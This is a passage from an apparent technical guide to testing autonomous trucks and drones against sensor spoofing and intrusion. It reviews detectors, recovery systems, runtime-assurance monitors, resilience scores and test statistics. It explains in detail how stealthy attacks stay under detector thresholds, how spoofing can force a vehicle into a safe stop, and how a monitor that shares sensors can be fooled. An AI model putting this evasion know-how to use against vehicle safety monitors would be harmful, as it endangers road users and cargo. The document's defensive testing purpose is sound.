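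*Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) introduced control invariants, which combine a vehicle's physical properties and the laws of physics with the control program's rules. For example, if a drone's autopilot orders a turn, the detector predicts how far the drone should roll. The researchers added the detector to the control programs of 11 vehicles, including drones with four and six rotors and a ground rover. It detected attacks on sensors, on the signals sent to motors, and on the control program's settings, and it used very little computing time.

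This detector uses linear equations, in which each effect is proportional to its cause. In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) argue that linear equations are too inaccurate for vehicles whose physics is well known and non-linear. For example, the sideways force on a drone depends on the sine of its tilt angle. A linear model that treats the force as proportional to the angle itself is about 0.1% wrong at 5 degrees but nearly 5% wrong at 30 degrees. The detector has to tolerate that error during sharp turns, and an attacker can exploit the tolerance.

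SAVIOR instead predicts a four-rotor drone's position, speed, angles and rates of rotation from 12 standard equations. Engineers use recorded flights to find a few values for each drone, such as its mass and the thrust of its rotors, and they only do this once. For ground vehicles, SAVIOR uses a simpler model that predicts movement from the steering angle and acceleration. A heavy truck whose load changes on every trip would probably need more than this.

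| | Control-invariant detector | Kalman-filter detector | SAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Control outputs, such as the roll angle | Sensor readings, from a combined estimate of the vehicle's state | Position, speed, angles and rotation |
| When it raises an alarm | When errors within a fixed period exceed a threshold | When residuals within a fixed period exceed a threshold | When a cumulative sum exceeds a limit |
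| How researchers tested it | Three types of attack, on 11 vehicles | Stealthy attacks on a real and a simulated drone and rover | Simple and stealthy attacks, with the software running on a drone and a model car |

Quinonez and colleagues report that SAVIOR detected more attacks than the control-invariant detector, detected them sooner and caused fewer false alarms. They also say that a stealthy attacker could crash a drone protected by earlier methods without setting off an alarm, and that SAVIOR is more resistant to such attacks. Because they developed SAVIOR, their comparisons are weaker evidence than a test by a team trying to defeat it.

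Quinonez and colleagues acknowledge that no detector of this kind can predict movement perfectly. If the truck could calculate exactly where its steering and motor commands would take it, it would not need sensors to find its position. Wind, slopes and wet roads make some error unavoidable, so the detector has to tolerate at least that much.

### Stealthy attacks on drones and rovers

In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) attacked a real drone, a real rover and a simulated version of each. The vehicles were protected by control-invariant and Kalman-filter detectors. The attacker can change some of the vehicle's software and read its control data, but does not have full control of the operating system. She must also know which kinds of detector the vehicle might use. Recordings from five to seven missions were enough to build an accurate model of each vehicle.

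Both detectors add up errors over a fixed period of about two seconds, then reset to zero. An attacker can therefore cause almost the maximum allowed error in every period without being detected. On the real drone, the control-invariant detector allowed an accumulated error of 60 degrees in its estimate of the drone's heading over two seconds, and the Kalman-filter detector allowed 45 degrees over 1.9 seconds.

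The researchers tried three types of attack. The table shows the average results over five missions on the real vehicles.

| Attack | Drone, 50-metre mission | Rover, 36-metre mission |
|---|---|---|
| Small false readings, control-invariant detector | 11 metres off course | 11.2 metres off course |
| Small false readings, both detectors together | 8 metres off course | 9 metres off course |
| Short, repeated delays | 10 seconds longer | More than 20 seconds longer |
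| False motor signals during a change of flight mode | Landed 6 metres from its target | Not tested |

Running both detectors together was no better than running the stricter one alone. The errors are also very large for such short missions. In simulation, the drone was 30 metres off course after a 100-metre mission and more than 100 metres off after 5 km. At the rate of the shorter mission, it would have been 1,500 metres off after 5 km, although Dash and colleagues describe the growth as almost linear. Testers should therefore measure the damage on long missions directly instead of estimating it from short ones.

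The attack during a change of flight mode worked because the models predicted the drone's movement poorly when it began to land. The detector had to tolerate larger errors then, so the attacker could inject larger ones. In one test, the drone kept climbing after the command to land. The truck may be similarly vulnerable when it pulls away, brakes hard or leaves the road to stop.

The results depend strongly on the threshold. Dash and colleagues derived the thresholds for their own vehicles from recorded missions. For a different drone, the original developers had set a much lower threshold of 5.6 degrees over 1.8 seconds. When Dash and colleagues used that threshold in simulation, the attacker could push the drone only four metres off course in 50 metres. But a lower threshold may cause more false alarms, and they did not measure how many. The experiment therefore covers only damage, which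 is half of the measure that Urbina and colleagues propose.

Dash and colleagues suggest using different thresholds for different flight modes and varying the length of the period, but did not test either idea. They also acknowledge that their tests on real vehicles were limited. In some runs, an attack pushed the drone so far off its path that a fail-safe forced it to land. The landing stopped the attack, but an attacker might be satisfied with forcing the drone to land in a place she chose.

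Dash, Li and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later developed their own defence. They report in *PID-Piper* that it caused no false alarms and limited the damage from stealthy attacks in tests on three real and three simulated vehicles. The lack of false alarms may only mean that the tests were short, since a detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of trips has an 82% chance of completing 20 trips without one. As with SAVIOR, the developers ran the tests themselves. Defences against planted instructions also looked strong in their developers' tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them with adaptive methods, so an owner should have an outside team attack a vehicle detector as well.

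### Measuring the truck's detector

Urbina and colleagues found that data from normal operation give the most realistic count of false alarms, while simulation allows the widest choice of attacks, so no single environment suits both parts of their measure.

The truck's testers can therefore start with recordings of ordinary trips and run the detector on them with several limits. The recordings should cover tunnels, rain, worn tyres, and full and empty loads. For each limit, testers count the trips with at least one false alarm, and the trips with at least one on the unattended stretch.

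They then search in simulation for the most damaging attack that each limit allows. The attacker should know the model, the limit and the value of *b*, and have recordings from at least seven trips, because seven were enough for Dash and colleagues. If every truck in the fleet uses the same limit, the attacker needs to learn it only once. The search should include attacks that begin when the truck starts, turns or brakes.

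Testers should record the truck's greatest distance from its lane as well as its distance at the end of the attack, because a truck that swerves into the oncoming lane and returns has a final error of zero. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues found that one type of controller eventually reduced the error from an undetected attack on the equipment it controlled to zero, but the error could be large before then.

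The owner can then compare the limits. Suppose that one limit causes a false alarm on 5% of trips and lets an attacker move the truck 40 cm from the centre of its lane in ten seconds. A looser limit causes a false alarm on 1% of trips but lets the attacker move the truck 60 cm in the same time. Only the stricter limit keeps the truck in its lane. If stopping on 5% of trips is unacceptable, the developers need a better prediction or another independent sensor, because adjusting the limit won't solve the problem.

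Testers can also measure how far the truck travels before the alarm goes off when the attacker is less careful, since most thieves won't know the truck's limits. A false signal that adds 3 cm per check raises the total by 1 cm each time, so with a limit of 20 cm the alarm goes off after 2.1 seconds, or 35 metres of driving. Testers should repeat the measurement on the track, since the comparison may run more slowly on the truck's own computer.

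## Testing whether the system recovers without help

When the alarm goes off after 35 metres, the truck is still moving at 60 km/h with a false position, or with an intruder's code on one of its computers. Near the depot, the control room would decide what to do next, but on the stretch without radio contact the truck has to choose a response itself. Some responses can do more harm than the attack.

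### What the truck can do alone

The mildest response is to ignore the faulty sensor, but the truck has to identify it first. A disagreement between satellite position and odometry doesn't show which is wrong. If the truck drops the odometry by mistake, it may have little left to check the attacker's signal against.

Once the truck has dropped a sensor, it has to estimate the missing values from the others. How long this works depends on the task. If its odometry drifts sideways by 0.5% of the distance travelled, the truck will use up its half-metre margin in the lane after 100 metres, or six seconds. The same odometry would be 25 metres off after 5 km, which is probably good enough to choose the right junction. Testers should measure how far the truck gets in each task by keeping the false signal going until it leaves its lane or misses a turn.

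If the fault lies in the software, the truck can restart from a clean copy. If the driving computer takes 20 seconds to reload, a truck moving at 60 km/h would travel 333 metres in that time, so it has to stop first or let a second computer drive. The clean copy still contains whatever weakness let the intruder in, so the same attack may succeed a minute later. Testers should therefore keep attacking after the restart.

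The truck can also hand over to a simple controller that only keeps to the lane and brakes, or enter a safe state, such as standing in a lay-by with its hazard lights on. Trying milder responses first makes sense, but each attempt takes time. If the truck spends five seconds on each of three responses, it will travel 250 metres before it brakes. In some runs, testers should disable the milder responses to check that the last one works.

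### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance can manage both the handover and the safe state, using a monitor with a few rules and a backup controller with a few actions, which are simple enough to check thoroughly. On the truck, it could work like this, several times a second:

1. The driving software proposes a command, such as keeping to 60 km/h.
2. The monitor calculates where the truck would end up if it carried out the command and then braked.
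3. If the truck could still stop in its lane and short of any obstacle, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the monitor gives control to the backup controller, which ignores the driving software and brings the truck to a safe state.
5. The monitor returns control only under a fixed condition, such as ten seconds without a disagreement between sensors.

This can protect the truck even if an intruder has rewritten the driving software, provided the monitor has accurate information, acts early enough and hands over to a controller whose actions are safe. Testers should try to make each condition fail.

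Timing is the easiest to calculate. If detection takes 2 seconds, the truck travels 33 metres at 60 km/h before braking. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 46 metres, so the truck needs about 80 metres to stop. On a wet road where it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 103 metres, and a monitor set for dry roads would switch 23 metres too late. Testers can make the driving software steer the truck toward an obstacle at full speed, vary the load, slope and road surface, and record the distance left when it stops. They also need to count how often the monitor takes over on ordinary trips, since a monitor with a very large safety margin causes needless stops.

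If the monitor and the driving software share a sensor, an attacker can mislead both by falsifying its readings. Suppose a truck is travelling at 60 km/h, but an attacker makes the shared speed sensor report 50. The monitor calculates that the truck needs 60 metres to stop, when it really needs 80. If the truck starts braking 60 metres from an obstacle, it will hit it at about 39 km/h. Testers should falsify every input that the monitor shares with the driving software and check whether an independent source, such as speed measured by lidar, exposes the error.

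The fallback may also be dangerous. Many drones land automatically when something fails, but Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) warn in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that landing after an attack can put the drone in a hazardous place or in the attacker's hands. A truck that brakes in its lane could stop just beyond a bend. If there is a lay-by every 5 km, the backup controller may have to drive for up to 15 minutes at 20 km/h to reach one. To do that, it needs sensors, a map and more software, which make it harder to check. Testers should trigger the fallback at many points on the route, including bridges, bends and tunnels, and judge how safe each stopping place is.

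The rule for returning control needs its own test. An attacker who pauses for 11 seconds satisfies a ten-second rule and can start again once the driving software is back in control.

### Attacks that aim for the safe state

Even a fallback that works perfectly can help a thief. In the highest-ranked attack on the truck, the thief needs it to stand still, and she may be able to stop it by triggering the monitor instead of defeating it.

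*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines this problem in planning software, which decides when a vehicle cruises or stops. The attacker can only place harmless-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes, near the road. The researchers built PlanFuzz, which searches for scenes in which such objects make the planner far too cautious. It guides the search by measuring how close each scene comes to exposing a flaw. PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from open-source driving systems, with no false positives.

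The researchers expect such flaws to be common in practice, because developers make vehicles cautious to avoid accidents. They used simulation and recordings from real vehicles to study how attackers could exploit the flaws. Their results are good evidence that the planners have the flaws, but they don't show how often a commercial truck would stop for a pile of boxes.

These attacks exploit a fault in how the planner responds to real boxes, so they also get past most of the defences against false signals. The camera and lidar detect the boxes correctly, and their readings match.

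An attack detector can create the same weakness. Suppose the truck stops whenever its satellite position and odometry disagree too much. A thief with a cheap spoofer can make the reported position jump by 500 metres, and the truck will stop beside her. She wants to trigger the alarm, so a more sensitive detector makes her job easier. If the truck instead ignores the satellite signal and drives on with its other sensors, triggering the alarm doesn't help her.

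Testers should look for the easiest way to force a stop, then record where the truck stops and how long it stays there. They should not count a safe stop as a success if the red team planned it and could have reached the load. In the earlier example of 20 runs under attack, four of the truck's 17 successes were safe stops. If three of those stops met both conditions, the truck succeeded in only 14 runs.

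Making the truck less cautious is risky too, because a child may be standing behind the boxes. Slowing down is often a better compromise than stopping. At 30 km/h, with the same detection delay and braking, the truck needs only 28 metres to stop, so it could pass the boxes at that speed. Testers can place boxes at several distances from the lane and, in some runs, have a dummy move out from behind them. The truck should pass the boxes and stop for the dummy.

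### How DeLorean recovers from false readings

Experiments with drones and small rovers show that recovery depends heavily on knowing which sensors to ignore. Dash and colleagues first tested an existing method that ignores every sensor after an alarm and relies instead on earlier records and a model of the vehicle. They falsified only a drone's satellite position and accelerometer readings during take-off. Because the method also ignored the height readings, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10. After a second attack, during landing, it came down 15 metres from its destination.

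Their own system, DeLorean, also diagnoses which sensors are under attack. After an alarm, it checks how much each estimated quantity, such as height or heading, has jumped over the last four time steps. It treats repeated jumps larger than those in normal operation as evidence of an attack on the sensor that supplies that quantity. DeLorean disconnects only the suspect sensors and calculates the missing values from earlier records and equations for the vehicle's movement. In a similar attack during take-off, a real drone with DeLorean strayed at most 1.5 metres from its planned path.

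The researchers compared DeLorean with three other methods in simulation. SSR replaces sensor readings with software predictions, PID-Piper is the same laboratory's earlier defence, and LQR-O is the method that ignores all the sensors. The table shows the share of missions that succeeded.

| Types of sensor attacked | SSR | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
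| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

PID-Piper looks perfect when an attacker can falsify one type of sensor, but nearly useless when the attacker can falsify two. When all five types are under attack, DeLorean has no good sensors left and does no better than LQR-O.

In tests on three real drones and a rover, DeLorean succeeded in every mission when up to three types of sensor were attacked, and in 80% of missions when all five were. None of the vehicles crashed. Dash and colleagues reported an overall success rate of 93%.

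The conditions were fairly favourable, however. The routes had no obstacles, and the researchers added the false readings in software instead of transmitting signals. They counted a mission as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination, far more than the truck's half-metre margin in its lane. They also limited each attack to a range of 200 metres, so the tests did not cover an attacker who follows in a car.

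DeLorean also needs clean records from before the attack. It stores them in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds, long enough for its detector to catch a steady stealthy attack. The researchers tried three attacks that varied over time on a simulated drone. Two went undetected for long enough to corrupt the records, but the drone still recovered because the attacks had pushed it only about two to three metres off course. The truck might not recover, because an attacker who shifts its position by 8 centimetres a second for several minutes would leave it with no clean records.

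False alarms can disturb the system by triggering an unnecessary recovery. In 20 simulated missions in wind without an attack, DeLorean wrongly diagnosed a sensor fault in 5%, compared with 15% to 20% for three simpler diagnostic methods. Its unnecessary recoveries delayed missions by about 1%, compared with more than 10% for the others. On the real vehicles, recovery from attacks used an extra 14% to 22% of battery power, which a machine on a long mission may not have.

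### SpecGuard and a harder test

In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) tested DeLorean again under harder conditions. They attacked only one type of sensor at a time. DeLorean had survived such attacks in every earlier mission, but the vehicles now travelled through simulated suburbs, parks and high-rise districts, with obstacles on some routes, and had to finish within 5 metres of their destination. DeLorean's success rate fell to about 46%, and 81% of its failures ended in a collision.

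SpecGuard also reconstructs the missing values, but it replaces the vehicle's original controller with a neural network while an attack lasts. The researchers trained the network in simulation to follow 12 mission rules, such as staying 5 metres from obstacles and inside a permitted area. They graded the reward by how well the vehicle followed each rule, and the trained network broke no rules in 500 missions. A network trained with a pass-or-fail reward broke rules in about 25% of cases, even without an attack.

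SpecGuard succeeded in 92.1% of simulated missions under obvious attacks and 90.4% under stealthy ones. It caused no collisions, even in failed missions. Good estimates of the missing values were not enough on their own. When the researchers kept those estimates but returned control to the original controller, which tends to overreact under attack, the success rate fell to 45.8%.

In tests on real vehicles, a drone succeeded in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20, but each mission lasted only one to three minutes. The main reported rates for SpecGuard and DeLorean are almost the same, but they come from quite different tests.

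| | DeLorean | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors attacked | One to five types at once | One type at a time in the main tests |
| Obstacles | None | On some routes |
| Permitted distance from the destination | 10 metres | 5 metres |
| How the false readings arose | Added in software | Added in software |
| Reported success | 93% | 92% |

Even with SpecGuard, the attacks caused 13.5% to 15% of the rule violations that the researchers designed them to cause, and 24% when they targeted the satellite receiver and the gyroscope together. The researchers also excluded lidar spoofing and intrusions into the vehicle's software, so the results don't cover several of the attacks on the truck.

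Runtime assurance requires a simple, checkable backup, and SpecGuard's neural network isn't one. The truck could use such a network to keep driving after an attack, but it would still need a monitor to check the network's commands.

In both experiments, a vehicle that stopped permanently counted as a failure. By that rule, the truck in the earlier example would have succeeded in 13 of 20 runs (65%) instead of 17. An owner comparing recovery rates needs to know whether they count safe stops as successes.

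### The Army's truck experiment

The US Army Research Laboratory's experiment is closer to the example truck, because its attacks target a truck's computers and nobody outside can help. In *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience*, Weisman, Kott and colleagues (2023) assume either that the truck is somewhere remote, such as in the mountains, or that the attack has blocked its radio. The truck has to rely on its defensive software and physical robustness. For example, an engine with a mechanical thermostat is hard to overheat by falsifying temperature readings. The researchers call all these protections "bonware", by analogy with malware.

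The experiment was a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connected real vehicle electronics to a simulated truck. The electronics came from PASTA, a Toyota test bed with the electronic control units and internal networks of a vehicle. The researchers used the units for the engine and transmission and for the chassis. They simulated the truck, its driver and the terrain in Unity, software for making video games, because Toyota's own simulation represented an ordinary car and did not let them change the vehicle's weight or the terrain (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023, *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*). Another program passed messages between the real and simulated parts and carried out the attacks and defences.

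The researchers simulated the effects of three attacks without using real malware:

- **Fan:** the engine fan stays on after the engine has cooled, which wastes power.
- **Suspension:** the truck appears to be tilting, which forces it into a "limp home" mode with fewer gears.
- **Engine:** the main engine control unit behaves erratically.

The suspension attack is also an attack on a safe state, since the truck slows itself down to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

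The usual defence was to reload clean software onto the affected unit. Ellis and colleagues kept the fan controller offline for 20 seconds during the reload. The truck can't run without its engine controller, so a backup took over while that unit was reloaded. The researchers made the backup different from the main unit because an identical copy would be vulnerable to the same attack. As a result, the engine ran less well on the backup.

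They tested three sizes of truck with four cargo weights on five types of terrain, both under each attack and with no attack. They ran each combination 30 times with small variations in the simulated driver's speed, for a total of 7,200 runs. Every run under attack had a matching run with the same speed variations but no attack. The example truck's testers should pair their runs the same way, so that they don't mistake the effects of hills or differences in driving for effects of the attack.

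### Equations for attack and defence

Weisman and colleagues describe each run with a quantity *F*, the rate at which the truck accomplishes its goal, where 1 is normal. The attack reduces *F* at a rate of *M* × *F*, where *M* is the attack's effectiveness. The defence raises *F* at a rate of *B* × (1 − *F*), where *B* is the defence's effectiveness, so it works hardest when the truck is furthest from normal. Together these give

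d*F*/d*t* = *B*(1 − *F*) − *MF*.

If *M* and *B* stay constant, *F* settles where the two effects balance, at *B*/(*M* + *B*). If an attack on the example truck has an *M* of 0.1 per minute and the truck's defence has a *B* of 0.4, the truck's speed would drop to 52 km/h after two minutes and eventually settle at 48 km/h, or 80% of normal. Doubling *B* would raise the final level only to 89%. In this model, the truck returns fully to normal only if the defence removes the attack, for example by reloading the software. *M* then falls to zero, and with a *B* of 0.4 the truck regains half its lost speed in 1.7 minutes.

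The equation fitted the experimental data well. When the researchers attacked the engine controller of an empty heavy truck on a steady descent, its fuel efficiency quickly fell to about 92% of normal and recovered more slowly after the attack. Across the engine attacks on heavy trucks, *B* was at least ten times *M*. The researchers attribute this mainly to the truck's physical robustness, so a high *B* doesn't show that the defensive software is good. Testers can separate the software's effect from the truck's by repeating some runs with the software defence switched off.

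The effects of the other attacks also varied with the conditions. The suspension attack had little effect on a medium truck on flat roads but more on hills, especially with a heavy load. The fan attack generally did more harm to lightly loaded trucks, because the fan accounted for a larger share of the power they needed. In a separate example by Ellis and colleagues, the fan attack reduced fuel efficiency by about 11% over the period it affected, whether it began early or late in the run.

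These results support the method more than any particular defence, since the researchers designed both the attacks and the recoveries. Their data processing would also hide some dangers. They smoothed each run with a running median over 72 seconds, which removes any disturbance shorter than about 36 seconds, so a truck that lost its brakes for ten seconds might show no change. They then averaged the 30 runs. If one run ends in a crash and scores 0 while the other 29 score 1, the average is still 0.97.

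### Scoring the example truck

To compare runs under attack with normal ones, Weisman and colleagues calculate a resilience score, *R*:

*R* = accomplishment under attack / accomplishment in the same run without an attack.

Accomplishment is the total of *F* over time. If *F* is the example truck's speed, accomplishment is the distance the truck drives, normally 90 km in 90 minutes. A score of 1 means the attack had no effect on this measure, and a score of 0 means the truck accomplished nothing.

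In two invented runs, an attack begins at minute 30, when the truck has driven 30 km. In run A, the truck slows to 20 km/h for 15 minutes and then drives at 50 km/h for the remaining 45. It covers 30 + 5 + 37.5 = 72.5 km. In run B, it halts for 17.5 minutes and then drives at full speed for the remaining 42.5 minutes. It covers 30 + 42.5 = 72.5 km. In both runs, *R* is 72.5/90, or 0.81.

The two runs pose different dangers. In run A, the slow truck could cause a rear-end collision on a fast road. It also never regains full speed, so the attack may still be affecting it. In run B, the truck stands still and out of radio contact long enough for thieves to unload it.

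In run C, an attacker gives the truck a false destination, and it drives there at full speed. It covers 90 km, so *R* is 1.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* from distance driven in 90 minutes | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| *R* from minute 30 onwards | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Longest stop | None | 17.5 minutes | None |
| Regains full speed | No | Yes | Never loses it |
| Delivery | 21 minutes late | 17.5 minutes late | Never arrives |

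Measuring progress along the authorised route would fix part of the problem. If the truck in run C leaves the route at minute 40, *R* falls to 40/90, or 0.44. But *R* would still be the same for a stolen truck as for one that broke down at the same point. Weisman and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might make a system work against its goal, so that *F* becomes negative. They exclude such attacks from their study, though these may be the ones that matter most for an unattended truck.

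*R* also depends on the period over which testers calculate it. Runs A and B both score 0.81 over the whole trip, but 0.71 if the calculation starts with the attack. On a ten-hour trip with the same loss of 17.5 km, the score would be 0.97. An owner should therefore compare scores only if they cover the same period.

Combining several goals into one score can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Ellis and colleagues propose taking the root mean square of the separate scores, weighted by importance. Suppose a hijacked truck scores 1 for speed and 0 for staying on its route. With equal weights, its combined score is √((1² + 0²)/2), or about 0.71, the same as that of a truck that scores 0.71 on both.

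Testers should keep *R* as a measure of how much work the truck still does, and report safety and security separately. For each run, they need to record the farthest the truck strayed from its lane, the closest it came to other vehicles, where and how long it stopped each time, and where it ended up. After an intrusion, they also need to check whether the truck's software is clean. The owner can set a limit for each measure, such as no stop longer than five minutes outside a lay-by, so that a high score for speed can't make up for a stolen load.

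### Finding out which step failed

Developers can't tell from a low score what to repair. Another method, the Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST), covers the steps of a recovery. According to Weisman and colleagues, experts using FOREST assess several abilities, including how well a system can discover a successful attack, identify the affected part and reconfigure itself to contain the damage. The experts may use tests, but the framework doesn't specify which ones. Weisman and colleagues therefore consider FOREST useful for finding improvements, but not a measurement.

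Expert judgement can be used early in a project, before there is a truck to test, and it can cover attacks too dangerous to stage. But experts can't easily show that a new version of the truck is 10% better than the last.

Testers can combine the methods by timing each step in FOREST. Suppose that in run B the truck took 30 seconds to detect the attack, 14 minutes to identify the affected computer and three minutes to reload its software. The developers should then work on identification first. Cutting it to four minutes would shorten the halt to 7.5 minutes, let the truck cover 82.5 km and raise *R* to 0.92. Making detection instantaneous would raise *R* by less than 0.01.

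Testers can also use the steps to spot a good score that came from luck. A truck might restart the wrong computer just as the attacker drives out of range, then continue as if it had recovered. It would score well despite failing to identify the affected part. Testers should repeat such a run with the attacker staying in range.

### Comparing recovery with and without an operator

Weisman and colleagues mention that a remote centre with experienced defenders might help, but they leave it out of their experiment. Their results therefore show how much performance a truck keeps on its own, but not how much more it would keep with an operator's help.

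The example truck's testers can measure this by adding a third run to each pair. The first run has no attack, the second has an attack and no contact, and the third has the same attack with the control room available. Suppose the operator in the third run finds the affected computer quickly, and the truck halts for five minutes instead of 17.5. The truck then covers 85 km, so *R* is 0.94, compared with 0.81 without contact. The difference, 0.14 when calculated from unrounded values, is how much being out of contact lowers *R*.

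The operator should work under realistic conditions, with normal radio delays, other trucks to look after and no warning of the attack. In some runs, the intruder should also falsify the status reports the operator sees. An operator who trusts a false report might order the truck to drive on when it would have stopped by itself, so the supervised run could end worse than the unattended one.

Testers should record what the operator did as well as the score. If she usually solves the problem by restarting a particular computer, the developers may be able to automate that step. If she sees on camera that the lay-by is full of people and sends the truck on to the next one, automating her decision will be much harder. The owner may then do better to choose a route with a shorter gap in radio contact.

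## How many tests support which claim

Suppose testers attack the truck in 60 runs, and it withstands every attack without help. The owner wants to know how often an attack would succeed in service.

If the runs are independent and an attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding in each, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence:

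*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 runs with no failures, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, such a result would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same bound. The bound is this high because a truck that fails against one attack in 100 still has a 55% chance of getting through 60 runs without a failure.

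The table shows how many clean runs the owner needs to support stricter claims. It assumes 90-minute trips on a track that never closes, or 320 simulated trips a day on one computer.

| Claim about the success rate | Clean runs needed | Time on the track | Time in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.9% | 60 | 4 days | 4.5 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | 19 days | 22 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 months | 9 days |
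| Below one in a billion | About 3 billion | Over 500,000 years | 26,000 years |

The figure of three billion comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which proposes combining sampling with proof. If a formal proof rules out failure in all but a thousandth of cases, testers need to sample only that thousandth, which takes about three million runs. The method requires an exact description of the software's inputs, which testers can't give for something like a camera's view of a muddy road.

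### When clean runs count for less

Similar runs provide less information than the independent runs the formula assumes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for this to tests of language models, where many prompts are variations on a few templates. The truck's 60 runs might similarly consist of six recorded attacks, each replayed ten times. If the correlation between replays of the same attack is a modest 0.1, the 60 runs provide as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 9%. If all ten replays of an attack always give the same result, the 60 runs provide only as much information as six, and the bound is 39%.

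A perfect record may also mean that the test is broken. *Too good to be true* (2016) examines this problem in police identity parades. If 1% of parades have a hidden flaw that makes every witness pick the same person, confidence in the result starts to fall after only three unanimous identifications.

For the truck, the hidden flaw might be a transmitter with a loose cable. If testers expected each attack to have a 10% chance of success, they would have only a 0.18% chance of seeing all 60 attacks fail. If there was a 1% chance that the transmitter was faulty throughout the series, a fault is more likely than luck to explain the result, by a factor of more than five. The truck may also be better than they expected. Testers can check for a fault by aiming the same equipment at a receiver they know is vulnerable, before and after the series.

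### Attacks are chosen

The 4.9% and 0.1% bounds are valid only if attacks are drawn at random from a fixed collection, and they apply only to the average success rate over that collection. An attacker searches for an attack that works. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the truck meets the 0.1% standard, but a thief who discovers that attack can use it on every trip, with a success rate close to 100%, and sell it to other thieves.

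*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers a hypothetical set of 4,096 records, some of which may leak. If testers check 256 at random and find no leak, they can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 46 records (1.1% of the set) leak. This does not rule out a successful attack, which needs only one leaking record.

Skilled red teams learn from each attempt, so Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. By the formula above, one campaign with no successful attack gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that another campaign like it would succeed. Five such campaigns by separate teams lower the bound to 45%. Getting it below 10% takes 29 campaigns, which few owners can afford.

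A single campaign can still be good evidence if the team is much more likely to break into a weak truck than a sound one. Suppose the team would break into 90% of weak trucks and 10% of sound ones in the time available. A campaign with no break-in then has a 10% chance if the truck is weak and a 90% chance if it is sound, so it divides the odds that the truck is weak by nine. If the team would instead break into 85% of sound trucks, the same result divides those odds by only 1.5, even though the team's success rate against weak trucks is still 90%.

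These percentages are illustrative. The second is hard to measure because nobody can be certain that a truck has no weaknesses. The first is easier because the owner can plant a known weakness in a spare truck, give it to the team without telling them, and see whether they find it. Kaur reports that AI laboratories often build reference models with planted weaknesses but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

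### Covering combinations

Testers also have to decide which conditions to combine. For the truck, the eight conditions might be the type of attack, its starting point, the attacker's knowledge, the weather, the light, the load, the road surface and the quality of the lidar match. With four settings for each, there are 4^8 = 65,536 combinations. If the 60 clean runs were a random sample of these, the attack could still succeed in up to about 3,200 combinations under the 4.9% bound.

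One alternative is to test every pair of settings together at least once, such as fog with a full load. Any two conditions have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, and a run can include only one of them, so the plan needs at least 16 runs. Such plans are called covering arrays, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists the best results for small cases. Sixteen runs are enough for up to five conditions with four settings each. For eight conditions, the minimum is either 21 or 22. An array with 22 runs exists, so the number to plan for is 22 runs, or 33 hours of driving on the track.

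The saving is large because most of the combinations remain untested:

| Settings combined | Number of combinations | Most that 22 runs can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 448 | All |
| Three | 3,584 | 34% |
| Four | 17,920 | 9% |
| All eight | 65,536 | 0.03% |

Pairwise testing is good at finding faults that need only two settings, such as a camera that fails in low sun on a wet road. It could easily leave out the combination behind the satellite attack on Apollo, which needed a false position, a poor lidar match and an attacker who knew enough to wait for the right moment. It may also miss a failure caused by a pair of settings it does include. If the pair causes a failure half the time and occurs in only one run, testers have a 50% chance of missing it. Pairwise testing also doesn't cover values between the chosen settings.

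Simulation allows a more thorough plan. One computer could run all 65,536 combinations in about 205 days, and ten could do it in three weeks. But eight conditions are a drastic simplification. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. In its guidebook, the department also warns against confusing coverage of these conditions with code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during a test. A test on a sunny afternoon could run every line of the truck's braking code without including any difficult conditions.

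### Searching for failures

Testers can let a program choose the runs instead of spreading them evenly. In a boundary search, the program looks for conditions where a small change greatly alters the outcome. In the earlier example, the simulated truck began leaving its lane at a drift somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6 metres per second, so the program would try 0.55 next. In adversarial test generation, the program acts more like an attacker. It keeps varying the runs that came closest to a loss, as PlanFuzz and the fuzzers described earlier do.

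These searches are the most efficient way to find faults, but their failure counts can't be read as failure rates. Suppose an autonomous truck fails in ten of 1,000 random runs, and in 400 of 1,000 runs chosen by a search. The second number is higher because the search spent most of its runs on conditions that had already caused trouble, not because the truck got worse. A better search would have produced even more failures from the same truck. All 400 failures may also have the same cause, which one repair might fix. Testers should report how many distinct causes the search found, and how many runs it took to find each.

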